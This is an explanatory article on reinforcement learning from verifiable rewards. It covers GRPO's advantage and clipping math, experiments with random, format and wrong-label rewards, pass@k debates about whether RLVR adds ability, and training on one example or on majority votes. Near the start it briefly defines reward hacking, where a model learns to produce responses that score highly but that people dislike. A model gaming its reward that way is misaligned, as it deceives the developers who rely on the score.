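# Does reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards need a correct reward?

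## How reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem without being shown how to solve it, a program checks the attempt and returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Most often the problems are mathematical, and the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one.

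The name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models by Nathan Lambert and colleagues. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a second model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. The model being trained can learn to produce responses that this reward model scores highly but people don't like, which is called reward hacking. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking program, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) says the motive is to prevent reward hacking. Two months after *Tulu 3*, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. DeepSeek started with a model that had only been through pretraining (the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and raised its score on a hard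 school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9% without showing it any worked solutions.

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that they had trained one popular model on rewards decided by a coin flip. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. The explanation that the reward teaches the model which answers are right therefore seems incomplete. The details of the training procedure show why this result is surprising but possible.

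### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different responses. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and in this role it is called the policy. A rollout is a complete response that the policy writes during training.

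Most of the studies relevant here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In Shao and colleagues' setup, the training program picks 64 prompts and the policy writes 16 rollouts for each, 1,024 in all. A verifier program looks in each rollout for a final answer inside a box command, compares it with the stored answer, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates each rollout's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt. The update slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then writes the next batch of rollouts.

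Besides comparing a response with a stored answer, a verifier can run code against tests or check whether the response obeys a stated constraint, such as a required format (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). In each case, the verifier returns a single number at the end of the rollout and gives no feedback on the steps in between.

### From rewards to advantages

If a group contains $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

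$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Shao and colleagues reprint a test question about the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is 3√13. Suppose a model writes eight rollouts and two of them reach that answer. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero.

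This calculation divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does. Dividing by the group size minus one would give +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, but the pattern of pushes is the same either way.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Mroueh writes the advantages in closed form. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts earn a reward of 1, those rollouts get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the others get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A rare success therefore gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. With six right answers out of eight, for example, each right rollout gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations set the advantages to zero and the model learns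 nothing about the problem from that group.

If a fair coin flip for each rollout replaces the verifier, with heads earning the reward, exactly two of eight rollouts are rewarded about 11% of the time. When that happens, the mean is again 0.25, the standard deviation 0.433, and the advantages +1.73 and −0.58, but the advantages can go to different rollouts. If the coin rewards the first and sixth rollouts, the update pushes two wrong answers up strongly and both right answers down. The eight rewards are GRPO's only information about correctness, so it is impossible to tell from the size of the advantages whether a verifier or a coin produced them.

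When the coin rewards two of the eight rollouts, it is equally likely to pick any of the 28 possible pairs, and only one of those pairs consists of the two right answers. Over many flips, each rollout's advantage averages out to zero. This is true even if a strong model is right most of the time. Most of the rollouts the coin rewards would then be right, but so would most of the ones it penalizes, as Shao and colleagues point out. In the simplest form of the update, a random reward therefore changes the model but doesn't push it in any particular direction on average. The update in common use also includes clipping, which complicates the argument.

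### The update

GRPO changes the parameters $\theta$ so as to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $m_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its token $t$:

$$m_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

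The whole is easiest to read from the inside. The symbol $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio of token $t$ in rollout $i$:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

The numerator is the token's probability under the current model, given the prompt $q$ and the tokens before it. The denominator is the same probability under the model that generated the rollout. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since then. Training tries to increase the product of this ratio and the advantage $A_i$, so it pushes the token's probability up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. Every token in a rollout has the same $A_i$, so a wrong line of algebra in a rollout that reaches the right answer gets the same push as the correct lines around it.

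Clipping, the part of the formula with $\min$ and $\mathrm{clip}$, comes from an earlier algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it, a positive advantage pushes that probability up only until it reaches 0.60, where the ratio is 1.2. A negative advantage pushes it down only until it reaches 0.40. Clipping cancels only the pushes that would take the ratio further out of the range, so a token with a positive advantage whose ratio has dropped to 0.7 is still pushed back up. The ratio can still leave the range, because a large step or updates on other tokens can carry it past the edge.

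Clipping is meant to keep training stable. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. *DeepSeek-R1* uses $\varepsilon = 10$ in one stage of training, which leaves no effective lower limit because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. According to that paper, a small value discards the learning signal from many tokens, while a large one can make training unstable.

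The sums average over the tokens of each rollout and over the rollouts of each group, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts. Dividing by the rollout's length $L_i$ can bias GRPO toward longer responses, which a variant known as Dr. GRPO aims to correct. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the same model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001. Shao and colleagues set it to zero, partly because the penalty would make rewards harder to compare.

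The formula needs an old model and a new one because most people want to make more than one update from each batch of rollouts, and the model changes with each update. With a single update per batch, the two models would be the same, every ratio would equal 1, and clipping would have no effect. People reuse batches because rollouts take a long time to generate. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured rollout generation at 49% to 58% of the time of a training step, and cites other measurements of over 90% where responses are long.

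Shao and colleagues split their 1,024 rollouts into portions of 128 and make one update on each, for eight updates in total. *DeepSeek-R1* makes 16 updates from 8,192 rollouts. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, give four as a typical number, whereas the run in *DeepSeekMath* made only one. At the first update the ratios are all 1, apart from small numerical mismatches between the software that generates text and the software that trains. By the second update the model has changed, so the remaining rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy and some ratios may already lie outside the clipping range. Clipping thus occurs mostly because training saves computation by making several updates from each batch of rollouts, and it still operates when the reward is meaningless.

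### What the reward measures

The word "correct" tends to blur the differences between the designer's goal, the truth of an answer, and the verifier's output. The designer wants something fairly broad, perhaps a model that reasons soundly on new problems. Whether a particular answer is true is a mathematical fact. The verifier is a program, and the update uses only its output.

Whether an answer is true, whether it earns a reward and whether it is what the designer wanted can vary independently. A lucky guess is true and earns a reward, but it isn't what the designer wanted. A true answer in notation that the verifier doesn't recognize earns nothing, which is a false negative. Code that passes a thin set of tests but fails in use is a false positive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the absence of reward-model error the key advantage of RLVR and names this last case as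 the only way it can fail. That seems to slightly overrate real verifiers, which also reject correct answers.

A ground-truth reward is, strictly, 1 exactly when the answer is truly correct and 0 otherwise. Experiments approximate it with the answers stored in a dataset. The other rewards in the experiments of Shao and colleagues replace or drop those stored answers:

- A majority-vote reward is 1 for matching the answer that the model itself gives most often. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt before training and kept the commonest answer as the label, right or wrong.
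- A format reward is 1 for presenting an answer in the required form, here any non-empty box, whatever the box contains.
- An incorrect-label reward is 1 for matching a stored answer that is wrong. The wrong labels came from the same vote: the experimenters kept only the prompts on which the majority was mistaken.
- A random reward is 1 or 0 by a coin flip that ignores the response. The main experiments used a fair coin.

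The format, incorrect-label and random rewards are spurious rewards, meaning they have little, no or negative relation to correctness, though Shao and colleagues classify the format reward as "weak", along with the majority-vote reward. An incorrect-label reward is given for one particular wrong answer, unlike the inverted reward in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which is given for any wrong answer.

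In the distance problem, suppose the model's most common answer is 3√5, which comes from mishandling a minus sign, and one rollout doesn't box its answer. The same eight rollouts then get quite different advantages.

| Rollout | Boxed answer | Ground truth | Majority vote | Format | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3√5 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.38 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 3√5 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.38 | −0.58 |
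| 3 | 3√13 (right) | +1.73 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 3√5 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.38 | −0.58 |
| 5 | none | −0.58 | −1.00 | −2.65 | −0.58 |
| 6 | √85 | −0.58 | −1.00 | +0.38 | +1.73 |
| 7 | 3√13 (right) | +1.73 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 3√5 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.38 | −0.58 |

An incorrect-label reward would produce the same column as the majority vote on this problem, because the majority is wrong. The two rewards use different training sets, since majority voting also keeps the many problems on which the vote is right. In the format column, the only strong push is against leaving out the box, which gives no information about distances. Once all eight rollouts contain a box, that signal disappears too.

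### Models and tests

Most of the evidence comes from three families of models, all from 2024 and small by the standards of 2026. Qwen2.5-Math, from the Chinese company Alibaba, specializes in mathematics. Its version with 7 billion parameters is the most studied model in RLVR research, and it is the one that improved when coin flips determined its rewards. Plain Qwen2.5 is the general-purpose version. Llama 3 is a general-purpose family from Meta. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data, so researchers can look up what the model was trained on. A "base" model has had only pretraining, while an "instruct" model has also been trained to follow instructions.

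The tests all consist of competition-style mathematics problems with short answers. MATH-500 is a standard set of 500 problems from the larger MATH dataset, covering topics such as algebra and number theory. AMC takes its problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the harder contest that follows them, and the one on which DeepSeek reported its jump. The models in Shao and colleagues' study could have seen the 2024 AIME questions in training, but not the 2025 questions, which appeared after their training data was collected.

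Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single try. Shao and colleagues report pass@1 for MATH-500. For AMC and AIME they report average@8, the mean accuracy over eight tries, which estimates the same quantity with less noise. Pass@8 can be much higher than average@8. If a model solves a problem on a quarter of its attempts, its expected pass@1 on that problem is 25%, but its expected pass@8 is about 90%, because the probability of eight failures in a row is 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10. Training can raise pass@1 a great deal without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't already solve in some of its attempts.

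When a model's score rises after RLVR, the reward is only one possible cause. The model has also trained for hundreds of updates on text it wrote itself, under an update rule that includes clipping, and it may have learned to put its answer where the scoring program reads it. Much of this still applies when a coin flip replaces the verifier, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from the rest of the procedure.

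## What a correct reward does to the model

We can isolate the reward's contribution to the update mathematically, at least on average. We start with a single prompt and leave out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### The average update

Suppose the model writes response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ and receives reward $r(y)$. Its average reward is

$$V(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y).$$

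Training follows the gradient of $V$, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $V$ fastest. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so

$$\nabla V=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\,s(y)\,],\qquad s(y)=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

This is the policy gradient. The vector $s(y)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely. Because the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, making one response likelier makes others less likely, and these directions average to zero: $\mathbb{E}[s]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient becomes

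$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}[rs]-\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(r,s).$$

The expected update is the covariance between the reward and the direction that makes a response more likely. If the reward is independent of the response, the covariance is zero, so the expected update is zero whether the reward is given at random 50% or 90% of the time.

Using GRPO's advantages, which also average to zero when rewards are coin flips, doesn't change this. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. Because that mean includes the rollout's own reward, the subtraction shrinks the expected update slightly, to 15/16 of its size with 16 rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales all the advantages in the group by the same factor.

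### A model with two possible answers

The size of the update is easiest to see in a model that can give only two responses, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. Let its single parameter be the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Then $s$ equals $1-p$ for the right response and $-p$ for the wrong one. A ground-truth reward gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,s)=p\cdot 1\cdot(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot 0\cdot(-p)=p(1-p).$$

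With a fair coin, both responses earn ½ on average, and the two terms cancel: $\tfrac12 p(1-p)-\tfrac12 p(1-p)=0$.

The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO divides by it, so for a large group its expected update is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Success probability | Plain update | GRPO update | Chance that all 8 rollouts get the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
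| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.433 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Both updates are largest for a problem that the model solves half the time. GRPO gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems. At $p=0.01$, its update is 20% of its maximum, compared with 4% for the plain update. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because there is no right response to make more likely, or from one it always solves, because there is no wrong response to suppress. With eight rollouts per group, a problem at $p=0.01$ is nearly as useless, since 92% of its groups contain no success.

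*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares training sets of different difficulty at an equal rollout budget. Problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results for all three models tested.

### Many rounds of training

A gradient describes only one small step. Mroueh analyses what happens over many rounds of GRPO when the reward is 0 or 1. The analysis keeps the penalty for drifting from the reference model, drops clipping, and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy before the next one begins. If the previous round's policy solved a prompt with probability $p$, the new policy maximizes

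$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}}\;\Pr(\text{right})-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;\Pr(\text{wrong})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

This is a weighted contrastive loss: it contrasts two sets of samples, pulling one up and pushing the other down, with GRPO's advantages for right and wrong responses as the weights. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of every right response by one constant and that of every wrong response by a smaller one. Writing $p_n$ for the success probability after round $n$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for that of the reference model, Mroueh's recursion in log-odds form is

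$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\ln\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}.$$

(Mroueh adds a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The last term is always positive, so every later policy succeeds more often than the reference model, as long as the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 0, the success probability stays 0.

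The success probability doesn't have to rise every round, though. With $\beta=2$ and a starting probability of 0.10, the formula gives 0.37, then 0.24, then 0.26, where it roughly settles. The first round overshoots because the added term is large when successes are rare and smallest at $p=0.5$. If a prompt starts at 0.5 or above, each rise makes the next term larger, so the probability rises every round. For lower starting points, Mroueh proves convergence only from near a fixed point (a value the recursion reproduces) and only if $\beta$ is large enough for that point. One of the plotted sequences, with $\beta=5$ and a start of 0.001, never settles.

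I would not read the formula as a forecast of speed.

With the $\beta$ of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the predicted success rate jumps from 0.10 to practically 1 in a single round, but real training takes only a few gradient steps per round. Mroueh tested a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Average success on 1,319 test questions, with 50 samples each, rose from 21% to 37.5%. Of the questions Mroueh tracked, some climbed quickly to 100%, some oscillated, and those that started at zero hardly changed.

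The formula also treats each prompt independently. In a real model, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that improves performance on one problem can reduce it on another.

### Does a correct reward add ability?

In Mroueh's solution, a correct response that was a thousand times rarer than another correct response before training is still a thousand times rarer afterward. Training makes correct responses more frequent overall but doesn't add new kinds. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes the general form of this idea, called the distribution sharpening hypothesis, as the view that training mainly raises the probability of outputs that were already likely. If that is right, a correct reward supplies less new information than its effect on test scores suggests, and a less accurate reward might have some of the same effect.

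Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k at large k to test whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems. They reasoned that if it does, the trained model should still beat the original when both get hundreds of attempts. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO, using a reward based only on correctness. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

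The trained models won at k = 1, and the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others:

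| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-try accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once fell by five points. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded from such results that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of tries (k).

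Some of their evidence for that conclusion is limited. To show that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions, they measured the probability it assigned to them, but on only two AIME problems with 16 responses each.

A more serious objection is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues knew of the problem, so they checked the reasoning on the hardest solved questions by hand. Of six AIME questions that the base model rarely got right and whose reasoning they could judge clearly, five had at least one sound solution.

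Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one response has both a right answer and correct reasoning (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written steps before the answer). A second language model judged each response three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 problems using DAPO, a modified form of GRPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

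Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers could improve reasoning that it never inspects. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $b$. If a fraction $c$ of responses reason soundly and the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantage in a large group is

$$\frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{for sound reasoning},\qquad -\frac{c\,(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{for flawed reasoning}.$$

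With $a=0.9$, $b=0.1$ and $c=0.2$, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. The argument holds only if $a$ is larger than $b$. If a model's misconceptions produce right answers more often than sound reasoning does, the same reward reinforces the misconceptions.

Wen and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their paper's title. The trained model gained nothing on Minerva, and on MATH-500 and AMC the base model could also reason its way to most answers given enough attempts. When they started from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, RLVR gave no clear advantage in mathematics at large k even under CoT-Pass@K, though it did in programming, where passing a set of tests by luck is unlikely. The judge can also make mistakes, and they acknowledge that the trained model may simply have learned to write reasoning that the judge marks as correct. Even so, models can guess correct answers, so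 a crossing of pass@k curves on AIME is weak evidence about reasoning unless someone checks the steps.

### The evidence from 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossings exist. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang counted a crossing only if the trained model was reliably ahead at some small k and reliably behind at some larger one, using a confidence band that holds for the whole curve. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one passed, and only narrowly. It failed after a correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves visibly crossed for all four, but three of the crossings could have been noise.

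The token limit mattered a great deal. A response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong, and base models tend to run out more often. For DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an unreliable one at 16,000 and a reliable one at 32,000 on the same 1,000 problems.

Yang then built a cleaner test of 1,060 competition problems, removed overlaps with DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed 32,000 tokens:

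| Model after RLVR | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Reliable crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no |

So the narrowing is real for some models, but it is small and does not hold generally. Failures to find a crossing also call for some caution, because Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems often misses a shallow crossing.

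The losses come from a small group of problems. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. Average success on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, while the share solved at least once fell from 100% to 50%. Across the models, 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve were lost in this way, with the trained model repeating a single wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier. Among those that the base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts and the trained model still solved, the success rate rose by a median factor of two to seven.

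This doesn't contradict Mroueh's guarantee, which covers only the prompts used in reinforcement learning. A correct reward on those prompts can still strengthen a habit that gives the wrong answer on a test problem.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute diversity collapse to the choice of problems and the length of training. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it narrows the range of responses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

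They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. A run of 256 failures doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate produces such a run about 60% of the time. They got more convincing evidence by updating the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult tests. Those groups would have provided no learning signal under GRPO, which subtracts the group mean from each reward. This version instead gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the mean, so the update made the wrong answers less likely and shifted probability to other responses.

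*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) argues that RLVR sharpens abilities the model already has. Bangera and Gupta followed a small OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The high starting pass@256 suggests that the model could already solve nearly all of these problems, but the rise in pass@256 is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported.

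*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used a teacher-guided curriculum on 128 problems that the model had never solved, and raised pass@k on AIME at every k up to 256. This shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but the teacher's guidance supplied information that a correctness reward alone doesn't contain.

A correct reward can bring some new problems within reach, but most of the improvement in these experiments seems to come from problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10% of the Omni-MATH test problems on one try, but 69% within 256 tries. Anything that makes these occasional successes more frequent will raise the model's pass@1, whether or not it carries information about which answers are right.

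## Training with one labelled problem or none

In April and May 2025, shortly before Shao and colleagues published their coin-flip result, several groups reported large gains in mathematics from almost no answer labels. One group trained on a single labelled problem. Another rewarded answers that matched the model's most common answer to the same problem, and others ignored the answers and rewarded the model for confidence.

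### One problem, copied 128 times

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems and ranked the problems by how much the model's success rate on each varied during training. They then trained the original model on one problem, copied to fill a batch of 128, using otherwise ordinary GRPO. With 8 rollouts per copy, the model attempted the problem 1,024 times in each step.

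Training on the best single problem raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Ranking the problems required all 1,209 answers, so in a sense the method used more than one label. But the ranking mattered little, because nearly every problem tested, including some at the bottom of the list, raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points or more.

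The top-ranked problem asks for a wind speed, and the last step is to take the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7. The dataset's stored answer is 12.8. The untrained model already answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 samples, so it had little to learn from the problem. During training, its success on the problem levelled off within 100 steps, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. By step 1,860, its solutions to the wind problem had turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, but it still scored 74% on MATH-500.

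Wang and colleagues also changed the label:

| Label for the wind problem | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (the stored answer) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more precise) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| 929725 (wrong, and out of the model's reach) | 64.4% |
| No reward, only the entropy term | 63.4% |

The entropy term in the last row is a small term that their training software adds by default. It raises policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are. On its own, it added 27 points. With the label 929725, practically no rollout earns a reward, so nearly all advantages are zero and most of the gain comes from the entropy term. This explains why that label's score is so close to the score with the entropy term alone. Training with a usable label scored about 10 points higher than training with no reward, and training with a wrong label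 that the model could produce as an answer scored lower than training with no reward.

These figures are probably too high in every row, because they come from the best checkpoint on each test. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gains to better answer formatting, both when training on one problem and when training on the full set.

### Letting the model vote

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most common answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses, rewarding those that match the label. Each pass repeats the vote with the updated model, so the label can change, whereas Shao and colleagues fixed their labels before training. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over the 30 questions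 of AIME 2024 and 10 over MATH-500.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Its learning curve on MATH-500 came close to that of a model trained on the same questions with their true answers.

To see what the vote does, suppose that six of 16 rollouts give answer A, four give answer B, and the other six all give different answers. The vote picks A, and the advantages are as follows:

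| Rollouts | Advantage from the vote | Ground truth, if A is right | Ground truth, if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with answer A | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 4 with answer B | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| 6 with other answers | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The vote column is the same whether A or B is right. Training on the vote has the same effect as training on a correct reward if A is right, but if B is right, it makes all four correct rollouts less likely and the most common wrong answer more likely.

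He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where repeated voting leads. They include a penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the policy at the start of each round. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy for that round gives it the probability

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, and all other answers shrink in proportion. With $\beta=1$, chosen here only to keep the arithmetic simple, the example develops like this:

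| Round | Success rate if A is right | Success rate if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 62% | 15% |
| 2 | 82% | 7% |
| 3 | 92% | 3% |

Each real update goes only part of the way. He et al. prove that the policy ends up always giving its initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and its probability rises at every step. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, though the researchers checked them in experiments.

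The formula treats each problem separately, so it can't account for one of Zuo and colleagues' results. After they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the AMC problems, its average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its initial majority votes. If the model had converged on its initial majority answer to every problem, the two accuracies would have been about equal. The gap probably arose because the same parameters are used for every problem, so training on one can change the majority vote on another.

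### Why wrong votes do limited damage

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the voted labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this the "Lucky Hit". A wrong response should get a reward of 0, and it still does when the label is a different wrong answer. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, with the most common answer making up only 16.6% of the total, so most of them differed from the label and correctly got 0.

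However, the share of correct rewards is a poor guide to the direction of the update. Suppose that three of 16 rollouts share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 12 each give a different wrong answer. Then 12 of the 16 rewards (75%) are correct, but the three rollouts with the shared wrong answer each get an advantage of +2.08 and the right rollout gets −0.48.

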